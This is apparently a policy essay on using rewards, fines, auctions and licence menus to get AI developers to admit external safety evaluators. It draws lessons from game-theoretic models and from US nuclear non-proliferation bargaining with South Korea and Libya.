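Only the forfeitable reward makes cooperation the best choice. It is worth slightly less to an honest developer (34 rather than 37), because the provider might take it away by mistake.

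Without a fine, the forfeitable reward would have to be 111 to secure compliance. Fines therefore help a provider with a limited budget, especially since it will seldom have to impose them if they work. But a provider may have no power to fine a foreign developer, and would then have to rely on the reward alone.

The provider must also be able to withdraw the reward. It can stop supplying compute that it delivers monthly, but it may struggle to recover chips it has already handed over. Paying in stages similarly keeps part of the reward under the provider's control.

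### Detection and false accusation

If the provider catches only a quarter of concealment instead of half, L must rise from 111 to 250. The increase is this large because compliance depends on the gap between p and q, which shrinks from 0.45 to 0.2. If the provider penalised honest and dishonest developers equally often, no loss would be large enough to secure compliance.

The compliance condition also gives the lowest chance of detection that a provider can accept, q + (C + G)/L, which is about 47% when L is 120. This minimum corresponds to the transparency requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, and a larger forfeitable reward lowers it in the same way.

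Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that in the standard theory of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey in *law, public enforcement of*, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. The compliance condition has the same property, since raising q by one percentage point weakens the incentive to comply as much as lowering p by the same amount. FindLaw describes this effect for cases where people choose only between obeying and breaking a rule.

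In a voluntary scheme, false accusations do more harm than missed breaches. Both make concealment more attractive, but false accusations also harm honest developers and make them less willing to join. A provider that suspects a breach should therefore let the developer respond before taking away its reward, even if this lets a few guilty developers keep theirs.

Repeated checks can raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any given fault in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three annual audits. In the earlier example, a 32% chance of detection would require L to be at least 185. Three audits would reduce this to about 92, even though they give the provider three chances to accuse an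 honest developer.

AI evaluators probably can't count on an improvement that large. The calculation assumes that each audit is an independent chance to find the fault, but a developer that has hidden something well once can probably hide it again. It also assumes that the fault lasts for three years, but a developer may replace its model within months. More frequent audits would help with the second problem, but evaluators would need better methods or deeper access to address the first.

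So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but it depends on how hard the inspector decides to look. Game theorists have studied this choice since the arms control debates of the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) recount in *Inspection games*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a standard version in which the inspector bears a cost for each inspection and receives a reward for catching an offender. In equilibrium, the rate of offending equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching an offender, and the rate of inspection equals the offender's gain divided by the punishment.

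This implies that heavier punishment leads to fewer inspections and leaves the rate of offending unchanged. If punishment doubles, inspectors check half as often because that deters offenders just as well. The result depends on perfectly rational players who randomise their choices, an assumption the paper later relaxes. But a provider that announces a large fine and then cuts the evaluators' budget may get no more compliance than before. It can avoid this by committing in advance to a number of evaluation days and paying for them whether or not evaluators find anything.

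### The range of fines that works

A larger fine makes concealment less attractive, but it also makes joining riskier for honest developers. The total loss L therefore has a lower limit, below which developers conceal, and an upper limit, above which they stay out:

(C + G)/(p − q) ≤ L ≤ (R − C)/q.

In the example, L can be between 111 and 800. Since 60 of this is the forfeited reward, the fine can be between 51 and 740. This range is wide enough that a provider can make large errors in its estimates and still choose a fine that works.

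The range of workable fines narrows quickly as evaluations become less reliable. If the provider wrongly penalises 15% of honest developers rather than 5%, the fine must be between 83 and 207. If it also catches only a quarter of concealment, no fine works, because the fine must be at least 440 to deter concealment and at most 207 to keep honest developers in the scheme. The provider would then have to improve the evaluations or raise the reward to at least 95.

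Better detection lowers the minimum fine without affecting the maximum. Reducing false accusations also lowers the minimum, and it raises the maximum. A provider with money to spare may therefore gain more by paying for better evaluations than by offering a larger reward, at least when it cannot reliably tell honest developers from dishonest ones.

### Penalising refusal

A government with enough legal power can also penalise developers that refuse to join. If refusal costs a developer D, staying out is worth −D rather than zero, and the joining condition becomes

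R − C − qL ≥ −D.

A penalty for refusal can therefore replace some or all of the reward for joining. In the example, a government that offered no reward could set a fine of 112 for concealment and a penalty of 30 for refusal. Cooperating would then cost the developer 25.6 on average, less than refusing or concealing would.

However, the penalty for refusal does not appear in the compliance condition, and it can backfire if detection is poor. Suppose the government catches only 30% of concealment. Without a penalty for refusal, the developer would stay out, because concealing would bring an average loss of 3.6. With the penalty, concealing becomes the option with the smallest loss. The developer then pretends to cooperate instead of openly refusing evaluation, which is arguably worse because customers and officials may trust the results.

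A developer may also leave the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a theoretical market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Minimum safety standards increase spending on safety in this market, but strict ones reduce profits and might cause the supplier to leave. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice rather than catastrophic risks, and product standards differ from a duty to admit evaluators. But the same argument applies to any requirement that costs a developer more than it earns in the country imposing it. A small country, where developers earn less, is therefore in a weaker position than the United States or the European Union.

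### CIRCA, an auction for safer models

A developer has no reason to exceed a fixed standard. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) try to solve this by making developers compete. Their scheme, CIRCA (Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction), is an all-pay auction, in which losers as well as winners pay what they bid. A bid is the money a developer spends on making its model comply, which it cannot recover if it loses.

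The auction has five steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance. Reaching this level has a known cost.
2. Each developer works out what it would gain from deploying its model and from winning an extra prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. It takes part only if it expects to come out ahead.
3. Participating developers spend money on compliance and submit their models. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum.
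4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random and compares them.
5. Every model that met the minimum may be deployed. The more compliant model in each pair also wins the prize.

Under a plain minimum standard, every participating developer spends exactly enough to meet it. A developer whose model is worth less than the cost of meeting the standard does not take part. Bornstein and colleagues prove that under CIRCA, participants spend more than the minimum. If k is the cost of meeting the standard and v is what the prize is worth to a developer, its best bid is

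k + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(v) is the share of rivals that value the prize at less than v. Developers that value the prize more bid more, so F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning.

For example, suppose that meeting the standard costs 0.4 and that rivals' valuations of the prize are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A developer that values the prize at 0.3 has a 60% chance of winning it, so the prize's expected value is 0.18. Under the formula, the developer spends an extra 0.09 on compliance, which leaves it 0.09 better off on average. If deploying its model is worth only 0.35, it would stay out under the plain standard because joining would lose it 0.05, but under CIRCA it takes part and gains an average of 0.04.

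The proof relies on two stated assumptions. The first is that developers and the regulator test models on data from the same distribution, so both get the same score on average. The second is that greater compliance always costs more. Developers must also know the general spread of their rivals' valuations but not what any particular rival would pay.

Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions between two developers and found that a developer did worse if it departed from the formula. They also calculated that CIRCA would raise participation by up to about 15% and spending on compliance by up to about 20% compared with a plain standard. These figures follow from assumed distributions of developers' valuations, so they illustrate the theorem rather than show how companies would behave.

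Their only experiment with AI models tested the assumption about cost. They trained image classifiers to identify gender and varied the share of training images that came from a racial minority. As this share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data from a minority costs money, so fairness became more expensive as it improved. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness but does not show that it holds for dangerous capabilities or deception.

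CIRCA is a poor fit for external evaluation as it stands, because it rewards a good result rather than cooperation and requires that the regulator can already measure how safe a model is. Bornstein and colleagues leave the measurement problem to future work, but suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model or its weights, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest. The auction therefore encourages developers to join and to spend more, but it needs a separate way to meet the compliance condition.

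A provider could instead run a similar contest over cooperation, requiring a minimum access level from every developer and giving the prize to whichever offered evaluators more time or deeper access. Time and depth of access are easier to check than safety. Developers might still offer the kinds of access that burden them least rather than those evaluators most need, so the provider would have to decide in advance how much each kind counts.

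### Which rules a developer can evade by mixing models

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which safety requirements a regulator can enforce through incentives alone when it sees only a model's outputs. A developer knows what test results its system tends to produce, while the regulator sees only a limited sample. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn based on its test results, up to a fixed maximum.

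The menu must meet two conditions, which Singh and colleagues call obedience and feasibility. Obedience means that no licence gives a non-compliant developer an expected income above the fee, so such developers choose to stay out. Feasibility means that every compliant developer can find at least one licence that earns it more than the fee, which makes it a joining condition for compliant developers. Obedience is related to the compliance condition, but it keeps non-compliant developers out of the market instead of making them comply within it.

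Their main result is that a suitable menu exists only if the non-compliant patterns of results form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant. (Closedness is a technical requirement about patterns on the boundary of the set.)

Suppose a regulator requires an average score above 70 on both a biology safety test and a cybersecurity test. One model scores 100 on biology and 60 on cybersecurity, and another scores 60 and 100. Each fails one test, but a developer that sends each user to one of them at random will average 80 on both and pass, even though every user gets a model that would fail on its own.

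No menu of licences can solve this problem. The expected income from a mixture is the average of the expected incomes from its parts, so if neither model can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either, even though it officially complies. Any licence that pays enough for a developer to enter with the mixture must also be profitable for at least one of the failing models.

Checklists of several requirements usually have this weakness. Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round it. The regulator could also ban all mixtures of failing models, but that would exclude an honest developer whose single model produced the same pattern of results. Or it could set a minimum for a weighted average of the scores, which would let a very good result on one test make up for a bad one on another. A more direct solution for external evaluators may be to ask for each model behind a product and test it separately.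 Singh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the regulator sees only outputs.

When a suitable menu exists, the regulator can build it from statistical tests. The chance that a non-compliant developer passes must be no greater than the fee divided by the value of a licence. If the fee is 15 and a licence is worth 100, a non-compliant developer will enter whenever it has more than a 15% chance of passing. If the test is very strict, compliant developers may pass so rarely that they stay out too.

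Singh and colleagues report three experiments:

- In a simulation, a developer mixed three prohibited patterns of results evenly. A regulator that checked for each pattern separately gave it a profitable licence, while one that checked for mixtures did not.
- They trained two image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appeared against water. One classifier often relied on the background, which the rule prohibited, and the other relied on it less. With a fee of 15, the compliant classifier's licence grew to the maximum of 250 as results accumulated, and the other never earned back its fee.
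- In a simulated fairness rule, developers bet on their own models, and a compliant developer's stake grew as results came in. The rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups. Developers with a gap of 0.5 might still stay out, because the regulator used an imperfect measure, but those with a gap of 0.45 took part.

These experiments confirm that the mathematics works when the regulator can define a violation precisely. They use small classifiers and simulated developers, and the theory covers one rational developer at a time. Singh and colleagues also warn that requiring developers to prove compliance may raise the cost of entry and favour large companies.

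Their goal also differs from that of an evaluation scheme. They count it as a success when a non-compliant developer stays out, because that keeps it out of the market. In a voluntary evaluation scheme, a developer that stays out can still release its models. The developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and they are the ones evaluators most need to examine.

### A few large rivals and safety that is hard to measure

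The cost of cooperating depends partly on whether a developer's rivals join. Suppose cooperation costs a developer 20 if its main rival also joins, but 70 if the rival stays out. With the reward and fine from the earlier example, the developer gains 34 by joining in the first case and loses 16 in the second. Each developer will join if it expects the other to, and otherwise stay out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar problem between firms, in which a legal minimum standard removes the bad outcome. A provider that can't impose such a standard could make its offer take effect only once enough developers have accepted.

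With only a few developers, the provider also has less information about how well its scheme works. A tax authority can use thousands of audits to estimate how much evasion it misses, but an AI evaluator may examine a handful of companies a year, each with different systems, and nobody knows how often concealment succeeds. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies in a more general setting, but leaves open how to extend its guarantees to finite numbers of agents and to noisy or partial verification, both of which are involved in evaluating leading AI developers.

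The gain from concealment probably varies too, and is largest when a developer's model has a serious fault or a capability that its rivals lack. If G rises from 30 to 100 in the example, L must be at least 267, so a scheme that secures cooperation for ordinary models could fail for the most dangerous ones. The provider should therefore base the loss on the worst plausible case rather than the average one.

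Safety is also difficult to reduce to a single score. CIRCA requires a scale on which the regulator can rank models, and Singh and colleagues' approach requires a clear line between compliant and non-compliant results. Evaluators have neither for risks such as deception. The joining and compliance conditions require less measurement because they concern whether the developer provided the agreed access. However, p still depends on someone noticing a missing document or an altered model, and a provider can only guess its value.

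Finally, a developer must believe that the provider would carry out its threat. A government that relies on a company's models may hesitate to withdraw its compute or licence, particularly if there are only two or three alternatives. In the example, if the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government would back down after finding a breach, the expected extra loss from concealing falls from 54 to about 42. Concealing is still worth 50, so the scheme fails even though the reward, the fine and the quality of the evaluations are unchanged.

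## Rewards and threats in nuclear bargaining

Governments have long had trouble making threats and promises believable in nuclear diplomacy. The United States has used both for decades to stop other states from building nuclear weapons, which has left a record of what worked. Most of that record concerns giving up weapons programmes, but some of it concerns admitting inspectors. North Korea, for example, accepted international inspectors in 1992, after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula and cancelled a joint military exercise with South Korea.

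### How an offer can change a state's politics

In *Nuclear Bargaining*, his MIT doctoral dissertation, Reardon (2010) asks whether rewards or threats do more to stop a weapons programme. He assumes that every government, however authoritarian, depends on a coalition whose members disagree. Generals tend to want nuclear weapons, while diplomats tend to favour cooperation with other states. An offer gives the diplomats something to show for their policy, and it can compensate the generals for what they lose. People who benefit from a deal also have a reason to defend it later. A threat tends to help the hardliners, who can cite it as proof that the government making it is hostile.

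In Reardon's theory, a state gives way only if what it gains or avoids is worth more than what it gives up by complying, a requirement close to the joining condition. It must also expect that complying won't weaken it in later disputes, and it must not think it is being extorted, because giving in to extortion invites more demands.

Reardon uses "extortion" to mean a threat that a party makes only to extract a concession and would rather not carry out. He contrasts this with an "explanation", in which one party tells the other how it would react anyway. For example, the United States would have had less reason to keep troops in South Korea if South Korea had built its own bomb, so a warning that the troops might leave was believable and looked less like blackmail than an unrelated penalty would have.

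Reardon expects threats to work better against allies than against adversaries. Allies trade, share technology and defend each other, so each has a lot to withdraw. A government has little to withdraw from an adversary, so it is often left with broad economic sanctions or military force, which are expensive to use and likely to provoke a backlash. It can still offer a great deal, including trade, diplomatic recognition and a promise not to attack.

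He tested the theory on US policy towards North Korea, South Korea and Libya. For each country, he compared its government's responses to different American offers and threats over the years, then used documents, memoirs and interviews to trace how it reached its decisions. Inducements succeeded in all three cases, while sanctions succeeded only with South Korea, the one American ally. North Korea counts as a success because it froze its plutonium production for most of a decade, although that agreement later collapsed.

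Reardon calls the study a plausibility probe, a check on whether the theory deserves a fuller test. Three cases can't establish a general rule. All three governments were also autocracies that made nuclear decisions in secret, so his evidence is weakest on the struggle between domestic factions, which is how the theory explains why offers work.

### South Korea, 1974 to 1981

In the early 1970s, South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. A secret committee voted unanimously to start a nuclear weapons programme, and by the end of 1973 officials had a plan to acquire the capability within ten years for $1.5 billion to $2 billion. They tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. One of Park's advisers later said that the president wanted to be able to build a bomb within months,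 as leverage with other governments, but did not intend to build one straight away.

The United States discovered the programme in November 1974, after an Indian nuclear test had prompted it to look more closely at nuclear exports. Reardon's account of the next seven years includes five main exchanges:

| Period | American action | South Korean response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1975 | Threatened to hold up funding for a nuclear reactor | Ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but continued the programme |
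| August 1975 to January 1976 | Threatened to end civilian nuclear cooperation and military protection, while offering access to reprocessing under American control and reaffirming its defence commitment | Signed the French deal in September, then cancelled it in January |
| 1976 | Threatened to review the whole relationship | Ended the bomb project in December but kept much of the research establishment |
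| 1977 to 1978 | Planned to withdraw ground troops, and pressed both governments to drop a new French technology deal | Talked again of building a bomb, gave up the deal and continued related research |
| 1980 to 1981 | Accepted a new military government, promised to keep its troops in place and agreed to sell F-16 aircraft | Dismissed weapons staff and ended the remaining work |

American threats had unusual force because South Korea had few alternatives. Between 1965 and 1975, two American companies supplied more than 72% of the reactors exported outside the Eastern Bloc. In 1976 the United States still had over 95% of the world's capacity to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. This dominance was fading by the end of the decade. After American pressure won two reactor contracts for the US company Westinghouse, South Korea gave the next two to a French company.

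The first concession, ratifying the NPT, also restricted South Korea less than it appeared to. The treaty allowed its members to own reprocessing plants for civilian use, so South Korea could ratify it and go on acquiring nearly everything it needed for a bomb. Membership even gave the work some legitimacy.

Reardon concludes that the threats stopped particular purchases but made the programme more secretive, and that only the bargain with the new ruler, General Chun Doo-hwan, ended the programme. He considers two rival explanations: that sanctions alone were sufficient, and that South Korea was responding to the military balance with the North.

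The first rival explanation has some support, since the formal bomb project ended in 1976 under American pressure. But the United States was offering rewards as well, so nobody can tell how much the threats achieved alone. The project had also made little technical progress, which contributed to its cancellation. Related research continued after 1976, which counts against the idea that the threats ended the effort.

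It is harder to separate Reardon's theory from an explanation based on security. South Korean officials talked most openly about a bomb when they feared American troops would leave, and the programme ended as the United States promised to keep the troops there. That promise was an inducement, but it also removed the danger that the bomb was meant to address. Since President Carter had planned to withdraw the troops, President Reagan's promise to keep them could equally count as lifting a threat. Reardon says no definition reliably separates inducements from sanctions, because the difference depends on how the governments involved see them.

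Chun's arrival complicates the case further because he had seized power in a coup and urgently needed American recognition, which made the offer far more valuable to him than it would have been to Park. He also began dismissing weapons staff in 1980, before Reagan made his promises in person in early 1981. He may have been keeping his side of a bargain already under negotiation, as one historian cited by Reardon believes, or his goals may have differed from Park's. Reardon finds better evidence of factional politics in South Korea than in the other two countries, but Park had made many of the nuclear decisions himself and told few officials about the weapons work.

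South Korea was not fully open to inspectors even after the final settlement. Its scientists extracted a very small amount of plutonium in 1982 and did not tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, until 2004. The experiments do not appear to have been part of an organised weapons programme.

### Libya

Libya was an American adversary for most of Muammar Gaddafi's rule. The United States imposed economic sanctions in the 1980s and bombed the country in 1986, and the United Nations added its own sanctions in 1992. Reardon finds that the military threats and the bombing provoked a backlash instead of moderating Gaddafi's policies. The economic sanctions did limited damage, partly because Libya could sell its oil elsewhere, and mostly worsened problems the economy already had.

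Libya's relations with the United States and Britain improved through a long series of exchanges. The United States and Britain made concessions over the trial of the suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Libya later shared intelligence about al-Qaeda. Talks turned to nuclear weapons only after that. The United States also gave up its long-standing support for overthrowing Gaddafi, which Reardon considers the most important concession. Libya agreed to surrender its weapons programme in 2003 and handed it over the following year.

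Many American conservatives argued that the invasion of Iraq in 2003 had frightened Gaddafi into giving up his nuclear program. Reardon replies that the exchanges had started years earlier and that three decades of threats had produced no similar result. This is a good argument against fear as the main cause, but the invasion could still have hurried the last step. Reardon also rejects changes in Libya's security as a better explanation, because Gaddafi's nuclear decisions did not follow changes in the threats around him. The other alternative he considers, a change in domestic politics, overlaps with his own theory, in which offers work partly by changing which faction prevails. To separate the two, he would need to show that the reformers gained influence because of the offers, and his sources are thinnest on this point.

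Sanctions may also have contributed by allowing the United States to offer relief from them. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), a dissertation on how states bargain with their nuclear programmes, describes Libya as trading its enrichment capacity for this relief. The Libyan case is therefore stronger evidence for offering relief from sanctions than for not imposing them.

In *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, Bekaj estimates that sanctions alone succeed about 20% to 30% of the time, but he gives no comparable rate for inducements. Among states that faced major nuclear sanctions, he counts only Libya and South Africa as having voluntarily given up their weapons programmes. Libya also received rewards, so it is a doubtful example of sanctions working alone. Reardon points out that statistical studies of sanctions often leave out cases, such as South Korea, in which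 a state gave way before anyone imposed them. This makes threats look less effective than they are. Bekaj's recommendation to combine sanctions with rewards and monitoring fits these cases better than relying on sanctions or rewards alone.

### Early and late deals

A provider also has to decide when to make its offer. Bas and Coe develop a theory of timing in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They argue that a deal to stop a weapons programme is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it. States are most likely to reach one when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe that it is close to success:

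| Stage of the programme | Likelihood of a deal | Punishment for breaking it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | High | Sanctions | Smaller |
| Partly developed | Low | No deal to enforce | None |
| Believed close to success | High | Immediate conflict | Larger |

The gap in the middle probably exists because the programme has become too valuable for sanctions to hold a deal together, while war is not yet a believable punishment. In a related model of bargaining without a deal, Bas and Coe find that the threatened state watches the programme and attacks only once a bomb seems imminent.

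The prospect of a generous late deal can lead a state to refuse an early one. Suppose a state can have 30 now for giving up a rudimentary programme. If it refuses, it has a 60% chance of getting far enough to win a deal worth 80, but it loses 10 by carrying on. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 80 − 10 = 38, so the state refuses the 30. The other side would have to raise its early offer to 38 or convince the state that the later deal will be smaller. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a provider that always offers more at the last minute will have trouble getting anyone to settle early.

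Bas and Coe report that the history of deals over nuclear programmes supports their predictions. South Korea and Libya both fit the early stage in technical terms, since neither was close to producing material for a bomb when it gave up its programme. But Libya's programme was by then decades old, so a deal at a technically early stage can still come late in a dispute.

In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues more strongly for moving early. He focuses on American allies and partners that might acquire enrichment or reprocessing technology for civilian use, which the NPT permits. The United States could once deny them the technology, but France and Russia now sell it with fewer conditions, and punishing an ally hurts both sides. He therefore wants the United States to buy out these capabilities with political, economic and military assistance before a country builds them. He thinks this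 could work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan but probably not for Japan or South Korea, which already have mature civilian nuclear programmes.

In his earlier dissertation, Volpe looks at the same bargain from the side of the state with the programme. That state must threaten to build a bomb, but it must also convincingly promise to stop if it is rewarded. As its technology advances, the threat grows stronger and the promise becomes harder to believe. He concludes that a state is in the best position to bargain when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology. This is just after the point at which he later advises the United States to make its offer, so a state that understands its interests has a reason to hold out a little longer.

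### Why a continuing reward can hold

A state that offers rewards also has to worry that the recipient will take them and build the bomb anyway. Spaniel (2019) models a state that bargains indefinitely with a rival and can pay to become more powerful by building nuclear weapons. The state doesn't build if the rival credibly threatens a preventive war or if the weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts. The deal holds because the state would start building if the concessions ended.

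A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a bomb would let a state extract an extra B each year from its rival, starting a year after it pays k to build one. Both sides multiply the value of anything they receive or pay next year by δ, a number below 1, and do the same again for each further year. The smallest annual payment that persuades the state not to build is

x = δB − (1 − δ)k.

If B is 10, k is 20 and δ is 0.9, the rival must pay 7 a year. Stopping would save it 7 this year but cost it 10 in every later year, so it prefers to continue. The state is no better off building, because it would have to pay the bomb's cost of 20. If the bomb cost 90 or more, the rival would not need to pay anything.

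A single payment of 70 today is worth as much as 7 a year forever at this discount rate, but it would fail because the state could keep the 70 and then build the bomb. For the same reason, a reward that a developer keeps after a breach does not help satisfy the compliance condition.

Spaniel, Bas and Coe, and Volpe all expect some states to accept restraint in return for rewards, but they disagree about what makes this possible. Spaniel's own summary on Game Theory 101, *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, argues that a worried state needs to concede nothing if it can credibly threaten preventive war. Bas and Coe find that a state facing immediate conflict still gets a generous late deal. The difference may come from how much each side can see. A threat of war works best if nobody can build in secret. In a related model by Bas and Coe, a state has imperfect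 information about its rival's programme, which leads to crises and sometimes to mistaken wars. Both sides would then make concessions to avoid that risk.

Bas and Coe also disagree with Volpe about late deals. They expect the reward to grow as a programme nears success. Volpe's dissertation suggests that an advanced state must accept burdensome restrictions in return for modest rewards, as he thinks Iran did, because others no longer trust its promises. In either case, a provider should be wary of waiting, since it will end up giving a larger reward or getting a promise it finds harder to believe.

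### Paying those who threaten

Rewarding restraint may encourage other states to make threats, a problem known as moral hazard. South Korea is an awkward case for those who favour rewards. In June 1975, Park told American journalists that his country could build nuclear weapons and would do so if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection. By the end of that year, President Ford had announced a new Pacific policy that reaffirmed America's commitment to South Korea. Reardon describes this as essentially reversing the previous policy of reducing America's role in Asia.

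According to Volpe's dissertation, Japan also used the possibility that it would build a nuclear bomb in the 1960s to help recover Okinawa from American control, and Italy used the same tactic to seek more military assistance. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that more states would exploit their ability to build nuclear weapons without building them.

Reardon replies that threats can be worse. In his North Korean and Libyan cases, they led to escalation, and the North Korean crisis nearly ended in war. He finds no sign that inducements invited greater challenges, as critics of appeasement expect them to. This is reassuring about the states that received rewards, but the critics also worry about the states that were watching. Three case studies provide little evidence of how many governments started a programme because they had seen another government rewarded.

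An early buyout reduces the problem because a state doesn't have to build or threaten anything to qualify. Volpe still considers moral hazard a high risk of his proposal, presumably because a country could fake interest in enrichment to attract an offer. In Spaniel's model, a state gets no concessions if building would cost it too much, which gives some protection against bluffing. But if only believable threats earn concessions, governments have a reason to spend money making their threats believable.

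The same problem could arise with AI developers, though this is an inference. If a government paid only developers that refused evaluators, a developer that already accepts them would have reason to regret it. It might refuse next time, or delay an agreement it would have signed anyway. Whoever provides the reward could avoid this by making the same offer to every developer that meets the terms, including those that already cooperate, but would then pay for some cooperation it could have had for free. The provider could also announce in advance that the reward will shrink over time, to counter the temptation to wait that Bas and Coe describe.

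### What carries over to AI developers

Many people have proposed an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject the comparison. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of weapons. Second, nuclear weapons and reactors require plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can keep from the rest. AI has no real equivalent to these materials, since smugglers have moved advanced chips to China and developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article recommends that governments rely on standards and existing regulators, such as those for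 medicines and aviation.

These are strong arguments against trying to stop the spread of AI in general. They matter less for external evaluation, where a small number of companies would admit evaluators but still keep and sell their models. A developer also gives up much less by admitting evaluators than a state does by abandoning a weapons programme, so a provider might need to offer less.

All of the nuclear evidence comes from states, so any application to AI developers is an inference. The differences between companies and states also affect which findings are likely to apply.

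A developer can't answer a threat with war, and its home government has legal power over it. Reardon's finding that threats often fail against adversaries is therefore a poor guide to how a government should treat a developer on its own territory. That developer is more like an American ally in his cases, because it may depend on the government for contracts, permits and protection from foreign theft. A developer based in a rival country is more like an adversary, and Reardon found that only rewards worked with adversaries.

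South Korea's case also suggests that if a government relies on threats, a developer might sign whatever document the government demands but continue to withhold what evaluators most need, much as South Korea ratified the NPT while pursuing a bomb.

Reardon's distinction between extortion and explanation may apply more directly. A defence ministry could tell a developer that it won't buy a model no outsider has tested, because it can't judge the risk. If the ministry would refuse to buy the model even if it weren't trying to influence the developer, the warning is believable and the developer has little reason to see it as blackmail. A threat to delay the developer's unrelated building permits would be less believable and would probably cause more resentment.

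His theory of factions is appealing because AI companies clearly have factions, as the disagreement among OpenAI staff over auditors' access suggests. A reward might help employees who favour deeper access persuade colleagues who care more about release dates, while a threat might help those who distrust regulators. But this part of his theory had the weakest evidence even for states. The effect could also be weaker in companies than in governments, because a chief executive can dismiss the safety faction and its members can leave for a competitor.

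Alternatives probably matter for AI incentives too. The United States lost influence over South Korea's nuclear industry once French companies could supply it. A government that offers chips to an AI developer would have little influence if the developer could buy equivalent ones elsewhere. The AI Frontiers argument about scarce inputs supports the nuclear evidence, because a reward is only as strong as the provider's control over it. Competition between developers could temporarily increase a reward's value if the reward gave one company something its rivals lacked.

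Spaniel's point about continuing rewards requires the fewest assumptions about states. It depends on the developer losing something if it stops cooperating and the provider losing something if it stops providing the reward. Delivering the reward monthly is an easy way to give the developer something to lose. The provider's loss is less certain. A government that cares little about external evaluation, or whose new administration does, may let the reward lapse even though the developer has kept its promises. A developer that expects this will value the offer less from the start.

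The timing results are harder to apply to AI. Bas and Coe assume a programme that approaches a single point of success, but developers release new models every few months and improve them gradually. The closest equivalent is probably a single release. Before training begins, a developer could agree to admit evaluators and plan its schedule around them with little disruption. A week before launch, the same agreement might delay the release, so the developer would want much more in return. A government that could block the release could make a severe threat at that point, as in a late nuclear deal, but one that couldn't would have only the larger reward to offer. Bargaining starts again with each model, so a developer that won better terms by waiting would expect to do so again.

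## Conditional, staged and unconditional offers

Even after a provider and a developer agree on a price, they have to decide who goes first. A developer that admits evaluators before it receives anything must trust the provider to pay, while a provider that pays in advance must trust the developer to admit them. The three forms of offer divide this risk differently:

| Form | Who moves first | Who loses if the other side breaks off | What the offer reveals |
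|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The developer | The developer, if the provider refuses to pay | Little about the provider until it pays. A developer that accepts probably expects to cope with what evaluators find |
| Staged | Each in turn | Whichever side acted last, usually by one step | A growing record of whether each side keeps its word |
| Unconditional | The provider | The provider, which loses the whole gift | Possibly the provider's goodwill, but nothing about the developer, since anyone would accept a free gift |

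A gift is evidence of goodwill only if a provider with bad intentions would be unlikely to make it. A government that gives up a power it could have used against a developer therefore offers stronger evidence of goodwill than one that lends the developer surplus office space. Refusals can also be hard to interpret, because a developer that turns down a large conditional offer may have a dangerous model to hide or may simply fear leaks. The first steps of a staged offer can help distinguish these explanations, because a developer that fears only leaks can accept a step that exposes no secrets.

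### A reward in four payments

Suppose a provider offers a developer 100 for a four-step evaluation, paid as 25 after each step. Each step costs the developer 10, so it nets 15 a step. Before any step, the developer can stop cooperating and gain 20, perhaps by releasing its model earlier. It then keeps the payments it has already received but gets no further payments.

At the start, finishing the whole evaluation is worth 60 to the developer. At the last step, finishing is worth only 15, so the developer stops and takes the 20 it can get by stopping. It completes the earlier steps because each one earns it 15 and leaves the 20 available. The provider pays 75 and gets three quarters of the evaluation.

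The provider can prevent this without spending more by paying 20 after each of the first three steps and 40 after the last:

| Before step | Gain from finishing, with four payments of 25 | Gain from finishing, with payments of 20, 20, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 |

Finishing is now always worth more than the 20 from stopping, but the developer has to trust the provider for longer. If the provider doesn't make the last payment, the developer ends up with 20, compared with 35 under the previous schedule. The provider also has more reason to default, since it would already have its evaluation and would save 40 rather than 25. The two sides could reduce this risk by depositing the 40 with a bank that must release it once the developer completes the last step.

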